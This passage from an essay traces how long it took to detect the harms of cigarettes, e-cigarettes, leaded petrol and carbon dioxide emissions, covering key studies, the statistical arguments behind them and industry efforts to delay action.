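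The estimate is rough because it depends on just two non-smokers with cancer. Almost every man in the hospitals had smoked, which left few people for comparison. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 59. But chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a million times, and the risk also rose with the amount smoked. Doll and Hill tentatively put the risk for people who smoked about 10 cigarettes a day at 19 times that of non-smokers, rising to 26 times for 20 a day and 49 times for 35.

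They also checked for bias, since the interviewers nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer and might have pressed them harder about smoking. Because of hospital mistakes, the interviewers saw 209 patients who they thought had lung cancer but did not. These patients reported the same smoking habits as everyone else without the disease. If the interviewers had been exaggerating, these patients would have looked like heavy smokers too.

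Doll later told Cancer World that he and Hill had also compared countries and found little lung cancer where people did not smoke. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published an American study of 605 men with lung cancer in the same year as the London study, and got much the same result. The discovery owed little to luck, because several groups were working on the problem.

### Following the doctors

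A case-control study depends on what sick people remember. In a cohort study, researchers record people's habits first and then wait to see who falls ill. In 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to Britain's doctors to ask whether they smoked. Doctors were easy to follow because they had to stay on the medical register to practise. Two-thirds replied, including 34,439 men.

In the first four and a half years, the age-adjusted yearly death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers and 166 among men who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. The difference appeared this quickly because many of the doctors had already smoked for decades. In the United States, the Surgeon General's 1964 report combined seven cohort studies and found that smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*.

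The doctors study also found harm that nobody had been looking for. Lung cancer accounted for less than half of the extra deaths among smokers, and heart disease caused many of the others. The case-control study could not have shown this, since it covered only one disease. Heart disease was also common among non-smokers, so a doctor had little reason to connect a heart attack with cigarettes. People noticed the increase in lung cancer partly because the disease had been so rare.

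The study continued for 50 years. Doll, Peto and colleagues (2004) report in *Mortality in relation to smoking* that men born between 1900 and 1930 who kept smoking cigarettes died about 10 years younger than men who had never smoked. Stopping at 60 gained about 3 years of life, at 50 about 6, at 40 about 9 and at 30 about 10.

It took most of those 50 years to see the full effect. In the 1950s, smokers aged 70 to 89 had a death rate only 16 percent higher than non-smokers of the same age. That figure understated the harm of lifelong smoking because these men had grown up before cigarettes were common. By the 1990s, smokers of that age had smoked since their youth, and their death rate was 2.8 times that of non-smokers. As late as the 1980s, according to Doll and colleagues, experts still greatly underestimated the number of deaths that a lifetime of smoking would cause.

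### Fisher's objection

The statistician Ronald Fisher had developed much of the theory of randomised experiments, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. But nobody could ethically assign people at random to smoke for 30 years. Without such an experiment, other explanations for the link between smoking and cancer remained possible, and Fisher suggested two in *Cancer and Smoking*. Early cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke, or some people might have genes that inclined them both to smoke and to get cancer.

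Fisher (1958), in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, supported the second idea with German data on adult male twins. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 24 percent of identical pairs and 51 percent of non-identical pairs, so genes probably do influence smoking. He also pointed out that lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than others to say they inhaled, a finding Doll and Hill had reported but could not explain.

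His twin data gave no evidence about cancer, however. To explain the whole link, the same genes would also have to cause lung cancer, and their effect would have to be enormous. In 1959 Cornfield and five co-authors calculated how large that effect would have to be, in a paper reprinted as Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (2009), *Smoking and lung cancer*.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden factor X multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by *r*. If a share *p₁* of smokers and a smaller share *p₀* of non-smokers have X, then smokers will get the disease more often by a ratio of

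R = (1 + (r − 1)p₁) / (1 + (r − 1)p₀)

However large *r* is, R stays below *p₁/p₀*. The studies had found that smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, so X would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers. If 5 percent of non-smokers had X, more than 45 percent of smokers would need to have it. If 12 percent of non-smokers had it, more than 100 percent of smokers would need to, which is impossible. The heaviest smokers got lung cancer about 60 times as often, so X would have to be rarer still among non-smokers. X would also have to raise the risk of cancer at least as much as cigarettes seemed to. Nobody had found or proposed anything that met these conditions.

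X could still exist, but anyone who believes in it would have to find something very conspicuous, which other researchers would probably have noticed already. Fisher's theory also fit poorly with the death records, because a population's genes hardly change in 25 years, while recorded deaths from lung cancer had risen fifteenfold. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* credits this evidence with defeating his theory in the 1950s. In 1996, researchers finally compared identical twins of whom only one smoked, and found more lung cancer among the smokers.

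Another critic, Joseph Berkson, suspected that the non-smokers in cohort studies were unusually healthy when they joined. The reply was that, if he was right, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have shrunk over the years, but it had grown (Zwahlen, 2009, *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*).

### What could have come sooner

Detection is best dated to about 1954, when the first results from the study of doctors confirmed the case-control studies. That was about 36 years after cigarettes became common among young British men and about 70 years after the cigarette-rolling machine.

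The knowledge that cigarettes cause lung cancer came from death certificates, hospital diagnosis and statistics, which governments and doctors had developed for other purposes. Making cigarettes had not helped, because a manufacturer could improve the machine, the paper and the blend of tobacco without learning anything about cancer.

The link between cigarettes and lung cancer could have been established somewhat sooner. Müller published figures in 1939 that give an odds ratio of about 5. His study was too small and too loosely designed to settle the matter, but London had the equipment for such a study, and Doll and Hill took only 18 months to collect their cases. Many doctors also distrusted statistical evidence. Kennaway had pointed to cigarettes, but according to *Medicine and the Public*, his argument carried little weight because it rested on correlations.

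Latency accounts for most of the other 21 years. Doll and Hill thought the cancer appeared 20 to 50 years after people took up smoking. Julian Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, gives the standard model, in which the yearly risk rises as the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started. Someone who has smoked for 40 years therefore runs 16 to 32 times the risk of someone who has smoked for 20. Better statistics could not have found cancers that had not yet developed. Animal experiments might have given an earlier warning, but Wynder's well-known demonstration that cigarette tar causes skin cancer in mice came in 1953, after the hospital studies.

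### The industry's research

In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded them to pay for science that raised doubts rather than avoid science. The American Tobacco Company also studied its own workers, many of them heavy smokers, and found no extra deaths. The Surgeon General's committee rejected the results. The company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and it did not know which workers smoked.

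Internal documents that later became public showed that the companies knew their products were dangerous, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, which concludes that their disinformation long delayed efforts to deal with the harm. Cornfield and his co-authors complained in 1959 that people would have accepted the same evidence about a new product that had no large industry behind it.

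### E-cigarettes

E-cigarettes are a newer product of this kind. They heat a liquid, which usually contains nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales, and they burn no tobacco. They have been widely available for less than 20 years. *Vaping, smoking and risk of early onset lung cancer* reports that more than 1.6 million American school students used them in 2024.

Doctors can quickly find the early effects of vaping. In 2019 American hospitals began to admit young people with severe lung injuries, and within months investigators had traced most cases to vitamin E acetate, an additive found mainly in illicit cannabis products. Cancer is much harder to study. *Clinical Impact of Vaping*, a review from June 2025, describes an analysis of 39 studies that found no significant increase in cancer among vapers who had never smoked. Only two of the studies followed people over time, and 27 used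 cells or animals.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds. If vaping caused lung cancer on the same curve as smoking, the yearly risk after 10 years would be between 1/1,000 and 1/256 of the risk after 40 years. Doll and Hill could find people who had smoked for decades, but nobody has vaped for that long. *Vaping cessation interventions*, a review from July 2026, reports that follow-up in clinical trials rarely lasts more than a year.

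Many adult vapers used to smoke, so a cancer that appears now may come from their past smoking. A British project, *Scoping of Policy Impacts for Regulating E-cigarettes (SPIRE)*, found this problem even in research on the heart, where effects can show up sooner. Of 63 studies in one review, only six included vapers who had never smoked. If the extra risk of cancer turns out to be small, Cornfield's argument will not help much, because many other possible causes could be one and a half times as common among vapers as among other people.

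Scientists know far more about e-cigarettes than anyone knew about cigarettes in 1920. They can analyse the vapour, expose cells to it and look for damaged DNA in users. *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes*, a review from March 2026, concludes that the vapour is probably less toxic than smoke, puff for puff. In 2021 a European Union scientific committee found weak to moderate evidence that long-term use causes cancer. *Exploring the carcinogenic potential of e-cigarettes* (Herrera-Serna and Bologna-Molina, 2026) describes growing evidence that the vapour can damage cells in ways relevant to cancer.

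The first warnings have come much sooner for vaping than they did for cigarettes, but laboratory tests cannot yet show how many people, if any, will fall ill. If the delay is similar to that for cigarettes, students who vaped in 2024 would develop any resulting cancers between about 2044 and 2074.

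## Lead in petrol

People knew that lead was poisonous long before anyone put it in petrol, whereas doctors had to discover that cigarettes were dangerous. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, traces the warnings back to the first century, when the physician Dioscorides described lead's effects on the mind. In 1768 George Baker showed that the colic that struck Devon every autumn came from lead in the cider mills, and the mill owners and clergy condemned him for it. Benjamin Franklin wrote about lead poisoning among tradesmen in 1786 and remarked on how long people may know a useful truth before they act on it. In 1914 American doctors reported the death of a child who had chewed the lead paint on his crib.

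When leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, nobody knew how much lead would reach people in the street, or whether such a small dose could hurt them.

### The warnings of 1922 to 1925

In 1921 car engines tended to knock, meaning the fuel burned too suddenly, which kept engineers from making them more efficient. That December Thomas Midgley, who later developed CFCs, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped the knock and cost about a penny. Alcohol also worked, and two months earlier Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30 percent alcohol. But General Motors expected to make more money from lead, according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik 2005).

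In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, trace the response through archived letters. One official wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. This is Wildavsky's trial and error, applied to a poison that builds up slowly in the body. The Surgeon General then wrote to the chairman of DuPont, the chemical company that was to make the additive. Midgley replied on 30 December, about a month before sales began, that the companies had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He expected lead to be undetectable on the average street.

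General Motors next paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. Under the final contract, the Bureau had to submit its papers for approval to the Ethyl Corporation, the new company that sold the additive.

The first victims of leaded petrol were the men who made it. In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. By the following May, counts of deaths across all the plants ranged from 11 to 15. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that it had found no danger to the public in its animal experiments. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on lead, pointed out that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let dust build up.

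Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the danger. Several histories place this prediction at a government conference in May 1925, but *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) traces it to a speech on 21 April.

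At the conference on 20 May, Henderson tried to calculate how much lead a man would breathe in on a busy street. He had measured carbon monoxide in the streets of New York and used it as a stand-in for lead. He estimated that an engine running on leaded petrol would emit about 1 milligram of lead with every 0.8 litres of carbon monoxide. The gas made up about 1 part in 10,000 of the air in a busy street. A man who breathed 4,000 to 5,000 litres of that air in ten hours would take in a little under half a litre of carbon monoxide and about half a milligram of lead. According to the transcript, the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Henderson added that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning.

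Later that year Reid Hunt of Harvard estimated 0.02 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of lead per cubic metre of air. He relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory, which found that most of the lead stayed in the engine. Henderson's figure works out to about 110 micrograms per cubic metre, more than 5,000 times as much. Philadelphia's air held 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms in 1977. Henderson was describing a crowded street, so the comparison is a little unfair to him, but both estimates were probably far off. Both men had to calculate because, as Mielke explains, nobody could measure such small amounts of lead before the 1940s.

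The two sides at the conference also disagreed about the burden of proof. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that only facts, not fears, should stop it. Several of the doctors wanted proof of safety first, a rule under which a false alarm would sometimes keep a harmless product off the market.

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months the committee studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities, some of whom had used leaded petrol for two years. It found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious chronic disease, and it urged the government to ask Congress to fund further research. The government never did that research, and sales resumed in 1926. The committee could hardly have found the main harm, which was to children, because it studied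 only men and for only seven months.

### Kehoe's comparison groups

The research passed to Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist in Cincinnati who was also Ethyl's medical director. Early in 1925 he had put leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated. When he killed a few from each group, they all had nearly the same amount of lead in their bodies, because dust had spread from old cans of the additive stored in the same room. Kehoe told the conference that this had completely spoiled the experiment. Henderson thought it a fair illustration of what happens when people leave lead lying about. Lead in the untreated group would spoil Kehoe's later work too.

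Kehoe compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with men who had other jobs in the same plant, and found lead in the excreta of both. Critics objected that everyone in the plant had breathed the fumes. He then went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers, their food and their utensils. Kehoe concluded that lead in the body was natural, that the body could cope with it, and that it did no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood in adults and 60 in children.

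Comparing two groups shows only the effect of the difference between them. Suppose that workers have 50 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood and their neighbours have 20. If both groups seem equally healthy, the extra 30 may be harmless, but the comparison can't show whether the first 20 are, because everyone in the study has them. Doll and Hill had found only 29 male non-smokers in the London hospitals, but Kehoe could not have found anyone without lead.

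Kehoe was right that ordinary people carried lead in their bodies. At the 1925 conference, Joseph Aub of Harvard had argued that they did not, because he had found lead in the bones of only 7 of 26 amputees. Scientists with more sensitive methods later found it in everyone. But Kehoe wrongly assumed that its presence must be natural because it was so common.

For about 40 years hardly anyone outside the industry checked Kehoe's work. The Surgeon General had no legal power over petrol and little money for research, while General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl gave Kehoe a laboratory. A British committee took advice from him and in 1930 found no risk to the public. Some governments were more cautious. An MP said in 1928 that Switzerland had prohibited the additive in 1925 (Hansard, 1928). In 1943 the American physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had suffered lead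 poisoning. The lead industry offered to fund his research, then threatened to sue him when he refused, and his research stopped.

### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject in the 1950s while using meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Two forms, or isotopes, of uranium turn into two different isotopes of lead at different known rates, so the proportions of these lead isotopes in a set of meteorites show how long ago the meteorites formed. Patterson measured them with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. Mielke recounts that Alfred Nier had perfected this instrument for the atomic bomb project, where physicists had to distinguish the same two isotopes of uranium.

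Patterson's samples held so little lead that a speck of dust could ruin a measurement. Lead from the air also has its own mix of isotopes, so any contamination changed the proportions and gave the wrong age. He found stray lead in his water and chemicals, on his clothes and in his hair. To get rid of it, he purified the chemicals, filtered the air and cleaned everything that might touch a sample. He calculated that the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, when most geologists thought it was about 3 billion.

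Patterson wanted to know where the stray lead came from, and he now had a laboratory clean enough to measure lead in things that contained almost none. In his 1965 paper, "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man", he argued that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He proposed calling the levels of his day "typical" and reserving "natural" for levels before human pollution.

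The journal asked Kehoe to review the paper. He thought Patterson woefully ignorant of biology, and recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. But Patterson and his colleagues then studied Greenland ice, which builds up in datable layers, and found far more lead in the recent layers than in those from before the industrial revolution. Meanwhile, Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

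Patterson's discovery is the best evidence for the optimists in the history of lead. While studying meteorites with an instrument that physicists had perfected to build a bomb, he found lead pollution that public health experts had taken for normal. But the discovery was partly luck, because he would have had no reason to worry about stray lead if he had dated his meteorites by the decay of rubidium into strontium, as other geochemists did. Someone else would probably have raised the alarm eventually, since the Public Health Service had begun measuring lead in the air of three cities by 1961.

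Patterson's measurements showed that people carried unnatural amounts of lead, but he could only argue that these amounts were making them ill.

### Needleman's study of teeth

Herbert Needleman, an American child psychiatrist, looked for harm from lead in children who seemed healthy. A blood test mostly shows exposure over the last month or two, but a tooth stores lead for years. So Needleman and his colleagues asked schoolchildren near Boston for the milk teeth they had lost. In 1979 they reported results for 2,146 children.

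Researchers gave detailed tests to 58 children with high levels of lead in their teeth and 100 with low levels. On average, the high-lead group scored between four and five points lower on an IQ test, and did worse on tests of language and attention. The researchers examined 39 other factors, such as the parents' education, and none explained the difference. They also asked teachers about the behaviour of all 2,146 children in the study. The more lead children had in their teeth, the more often teachers described them as distractible or disorganised.

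If every child lost five IQ points, about 25,000 more in every million would score below 70 and have a serious disability. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 percent of people score below 70 and the same share above 130. A five-point loss for everyone raises the share below 70 to 4.8 percent and lowers the share above 130 to 1 percent. Industry scientists dismissed a loss of this size as small, and it would be hard to notice in one child.

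A single study of this kind could not settle the question, because children in poor districts often breathe more lead and also do worse at school for other reasons. In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually rejected the charge. In 1991 he faced a federal inquiry into scientific misconduct, which Kovarik traces to a suggestion from a law firm that represented Ethyl. The inquiry also ended in his favour.

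More importantly, other researchers got similar results. In 2005 an international group combined seven studies that had followed children over time. A rise in blood lead from less than 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about six IQ points, much more than a rise from 10 to 20. So the first few micrograms seem to do the most damage, and Kehoe's comparisons could not test their effect.

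A reasonable date for detection is 1979, about 56 years after the first sales of leaded petrol. In 1988 a British committee still thought the evidence inconclusive, but the government had asked it whether the studies proved "obvious harm", which is a very demanding test.

### Catalytic converters and the fall in blood lead

By 1979 oil companies were already taking lead out of American petrol, mainly because it damaged catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel by 90 percent. They chose to do this with catalytic converters, in which these gases react on a platinum surface to form less harmful ones. Lead ruins the platinum, so new cars sold from 1975 needed unleaded petrol.

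In December 1973, the EPA had also limited lead to protect health. Its medical officers feared that lead would return if someone found a substitute for platinum. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting the rule and stress how much it owed to independent scientists. Ethyl and DuPont challenged the rule in court and won at first. In 1976 the full court of appeals reversed the decision because the law allowed the agency to act before it had proof of actual harm.

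Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. The average for children fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers also stopped using lead in food cans and house paint, so petrol does not account for the whole decline. But the decline was larger than even the campaigners had predicted, and blood lead fell similarly in other countries when they removed lead from petrol. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, a study from New Zealand, describes this removal as probably the major factor.

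The fall in blood lead gave researchers the comparison group that Kehoe had lacked. They could now detect effects in children with 5 micrograms per decilitre of blood by comparing them with children who had 1 or less. American health officials had set the level of concern for children at 60 in the 1960s, and by the early 1990s they had lowered it to 10. The average American child in 1976 had too much lead by that later standard. Scientists learned how harmful the ordinary level had been only after the United States had begun to cut lead in petrol, largely to protect the platinum in catalytic converters.

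### The lead that remains

In July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* credits much of this to a campaign by the United Nations Environment Programme and the World Health Organization. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

Lead does not break down, so much of what cars emitted is still in city soil. In 1974 employees of Ethyl wrote that nearly all the lead around houses came from paint. Mielke tested garden soil in Baltimore and found that the gardens with the most lead clustered in the inner city. Old painted houses cluster there too, but when he accounted for the age of homes in Minnesota, he still found that traffic was a major source. The flood after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 covered much of the polluted soil in New Orleans with cleaner sediment. Ten years later children's blood lead was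 lower, though new and repaired houses may have contributed.

People still take in lead from old paint, battery recycling, pottery glazes and some spices. The WHO attributes more than 1.5 million deaths in 2021 to lead from all sources, mostly through heart disease. Bjørn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank estimated 5.5 million for 2019. Their figure is higher largely because they included heart damage that does not come from high blood pressure. Nobody knows how many of these deaths are due to lead from petrol.

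Lead supports the weak claim, since people did learn of its harms, but it only partly supports the middle claim. Patterson could not have done his work without the mass spectrometer, but Needleman's study needed much less advanced equipment. Aub could measure lead in some bones in 1925, and psychologists had IQ tests, so a rough study of children's teeth might have been possible by the 1940s. Most of the later delay came from who paid for research and what they wanted to know.

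This case counts much more heavily against the strong claim. The warning came before the first sale but made little difference to how many people breathed the lead. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or two to three points per person.

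## Carbon dioxide and global warming

In 1925 Henderson and Hunt could only guess how much lead was in city air. Physicists did much better with carbon dioxide, working out roughly how much it would warm the Earth long before anyone could measure the warming or show that the gas was building up. But for half a century most experts thought the idea was wrong, and the few people who believed it were not worried.

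### Arrhenius and the ice ages

The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages. Sunlight passes easily through the air and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of this radiation and send some of it back down. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896), Arrhenius calculated by hand how the temperature at each latitude and season would change with the amount of carbon dioxide. He based his absorption figures on the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of infrared radiation from the Moon. He found that doubling the carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by 5 to 6°C.

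He also noticed that each doubling adds about the same amount of warming. The modern formula for the extra heat that carbon dioxide traps, called the forcing, has the same property:

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

Here C₀ and C are the old and new concentrations, and the result is in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the concentration gives 5.35 × ln 2, or 3.7 watts per square metre, whether from 300 to 600 parts per million or from 600 to 1,200.

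Arrhenius's colleague Arvid Högbom had calculated that burning coal released about a thousandth as much carbon dioxide each year as the air already held. At that rate Arrhenius expected a doubling to take some 3,000 years, and he thought a warmer Sweden would be pleasant. He predicted the effect but did not see it as a hazard. The historian Weart, in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997), calls the calculation almost worthless as a number, because the data were poor and Arrhenius could not work out what clouds would do. At best it showed that the effect might be large enough to matter.

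### Fifty years of false reassurance

In 1900 Knut Ångström published an experiment that seemed to refute Arrhenius. His assistant shone infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide, then removed a third of the gas and found that the remaining gas absorbed almost as much. The air seemed to hold enough carbon dioxide already to absorb all the radiation the gas could absorb, and water vapour seemed to block the same wavelengths.

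The measurement was slightly off, but the reasoning was the bigger mistake. The Earth loses heat to space from the high, thin layers of the atmosphere, and a tube has no high layers. What happens there is this:

1. Extra carbon dioxide makes the upper air more opaque, so the radiation that escapes comes from higher up.
2. The air is colder at that height and gives off less radiation.
3. The Earth now receives more energy from the Sun than it loses, and it warms until the two balance again.

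Arrhenius replied along these lines, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1931 the American physicist E. O. Hulburt calculated a warming of about 4°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, but he published it in a journal that few meteorologists read. *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, quotes a standard meteorology handbook of 1951 that still dismissed the theory because of water vapour.

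Guy Callendar was an English steam engineer who studied the weather as a hobby. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), he estimated that people had added 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years and that three-quarters of it was still there. He calculated that this should warm the world by 0.003°C a year, and readings from some 200 weather stations showed a rise of about 0.005°C a year. He was right that carbon dioxide was increasing, but his critics were also partly right, because later research has attributed most of the warming before 1940 to natural causes.

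### What the Cold War paid for

In the 1950s, there were still two objections to the idea that carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. One was that extra carbon dioxide would absorb no additional infrared radiation. The other was that the oceans, which hold fifty times as much carbon as the air, would take up the extra carbon dioxide.

Military research answered the first objection. Weapons engineers needed to know how infrared radiation travels through the air, and their measurements showed that at low pressure the broad absorption bands split into narrow lines with gaps between them. The lines of carbon dioxide and water vapour mostly did not coincide. Gilbert Plass, a physicist who did calculations for weapons engineers, used the new data and a digital computer to follow the radiation through the atmosphere layer by layer. In 1956 he reported a warming of 3 to 4°C for a doubling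 of carbon dioxide. Few people trusted the figure because he ignored changes in clouds and water vapour, but he had shown that the objection was wrong. He also warned of a serious problem for future generations, so 1956 is a fair date for the early warning.

Answering the second objection required carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that archaeologists use to date old wood. Coal and oil are so old that all their carbon-14 has decayed. In 1955 the chemist Hans Suess found that recent tree rings contained proportionally less carbon-14 than older ones, which meant that carbon from fuel was reaching the air. He then joined Roger Revelle, an oceanographer whose interest in how seawater mixes owed much to nuclear bomb tests and to proposals to sink nuclear waste in the sea. They found that a typical molecule of carbon dioxide in the air enters the sea within about ten years.

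Revelle found a chemical reason to doubt the reassuring view that the oceans would absorb most of the extra carbon dioxide. Dissolved carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic, which drives some of the gas back out, so the surface water can take up only about a tenth as much extra gas as a simple calculation suggests. Revelle taped a paragraph about this onto the draft of a paper that otherwise concluded the oceans had absorbed most of the carbon. Weart found the taped page in Revelle's archive. Other scientists took two years to understand what the paragraph implied.

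### Keeling's record

Nobody had yet shown reliably that carbon dioxide was rising. Readings from a network of 15 stations in Scandinavia jumped with every change of wind. Charles David Keeling, a young chemist in California, thought that careful measurements in clean air would give a steady value. According to AIP's *Money for Keeling* (2024), his first grant came from a foundation that car and oil companies had set up to study smog, and later money came from the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1958 the International Geophysical Year, which had also put a British ozone instrument in Antarctica, paid for stations on Mauna Loa in Hawaii and at the South Pole.

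Keeling used a type of infrared analyser that manufacturers had developed for monitoring factories. Most senior colleagues thought the analysers needlessly expensive. He aimed to set a baseline that someone could check in ten or twenty years, but by 1960 he could already see carbon dioxide rising, at about the rate expected if the oceans were not absorbing most of the emissions.

Funding was a constant problem for Charles David Keeling. Budget cuts ended his Antarctic measurements. The Mauna Loa record has a gap in 1964 because the instrument broke and he had no full-time technician. Officials at the National Science Foundation told him they would not pay for routine monitoring indefinitely.

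### From a column of air to the Charney report

In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at a US government laboratory, published the first calculation of warming from carbon dioxide that most specialists found convincing. Their computer model represented the whole atmosphere as a single column of air. Unlike Plass's calculation, it let rising air carry heat upwards and warmer air hold more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling carbon dioxide in the model warmed the surface by a little over 2°C. It also cooled the stratosphere, whereas a brighter Sun would have warmed it. In 1975 they repeated the experiment with a simplified three-dimensional model of the globe and got nearly 3°C.

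Many experts still doubted that rising carbon dioxide mattered. The northern hemisphere had cooled since the 1940s, and some scientists expected smoke and sulphate particles to cool it further. In 1979 the White House science office asked for an independent opinion, and nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole. Their report, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), put the most probable warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The better models gave 2 to 3.5°C, and the group widened the range to allow for processes the models handled badly. The group also looked for overlooked effects that could make the warming negligible and found none.

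That counts as detection, since independent experts had tried and failed to refute the argument. The warming itself could be distinguished from natural variations in the weather only later, and AIP dates the scientists' announcement of this to 2001. Satellites added direct evidence. Also in 2001, John Harries and colleagues compared infrared spectra that two satellites had recorded in 1970 and 1997, and found that less radiation was escaping at the wavelengths that carbon dioxide and methane absorb. Other satellites confirmed that the stratosphere was cooling.

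The detection lag depends on the starting date. If wide use of coal began around 1850, the lag was about 130 years. But by 1979 people had released more than 150 billion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels, about half of it in the previous 21 years.

### Could a poorer society have found it?

Weart stresses the role of luck. Each discovery of the 1950s came from work on something other than climate, such as infrared weapons, the dating of mummies or the disposal of nuclear waste, and nearly everyone involved treated warming as a side issue. He thinks that if just one of these people had been a little less interested, understanding could have come much later. A country without a large weapons programme would have had fewer of these chance discoveries, and no computers to do the layer-by-layer calculations for the atmosphere.

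Yet much of the work needed little equipment. Arrhenius and Hulburt had no computers. Keeling first found the steady background level around California with a pressure gauge adapted from a 1916 paper, so a determined chemist might have started the carbon dioxide record in the 1920s. The rise would have been smaller then, because people burned less fuel. In *Influence of Mauna Loa*, Keeling considered the rise in Arrhenius's day too slight to detect.

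A moderately rich country could therefore have had a decent early warning by about 1930 if it had paid a few people to study the question. Persuading sceptical experts probably did require technology from the 1950s and later. This supports the middle claim, although the useful technology was military and scientific, and mining coal and drilling for oil taught people almost nothing about the atmosphere.

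### How well the forecasts did

*40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* (The Conversation, 2019) gives a rough check of the Charney estimate. Since the report, carbon dioxide had risen by 21 percent and the temperature by 0.66°C. A 21 percent rise is about 0.275 of a doubling (ln 1.21 / ln 2), which implies 2.4°C of warming per doubling. This calculation leaves out other greenhouse gases, which added to the warming, as well as airborne particles and the slow warming of the oceans, which masked some of it.

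A fairer test has to separate errors about the climate from errors about emissions, because a forecaster may understand the climate perfectly and still be wrong about how much fuel people will burn. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), searched the literature for projections that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind them. They found 17, of which 14 came from papers from 1970 to 1993 and three from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They compared each projection with what happened from its publication until 2017 or the year the projection ended, whichever came first.

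The simple comparison of temperatures came first. Ten projections agreed with the observations, in the sense that the difference was within the margin of error. Four were too warm and three too cool. Next, to correct for emissions, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed for a given forcing:

implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF the change in forcing from human activity. With this measure, 14 of the 17 agreed.

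The correction removes more than half of the error in the best-known forecast. In 1988 James Hansen told the US Senate about three scenarios, and the one he thought most plausible overstated the later warming by 54 percent. But it assumed that forcing would grow 27 percent faster than it did, mainly because he expected more methane and more CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol then restricted. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an error of about 21 percent, which is within the uncertainty.

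Wide error bars make this kind of agreement easier, so the researchers also gave each forecast a skill score. A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means one no better than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 by either method.

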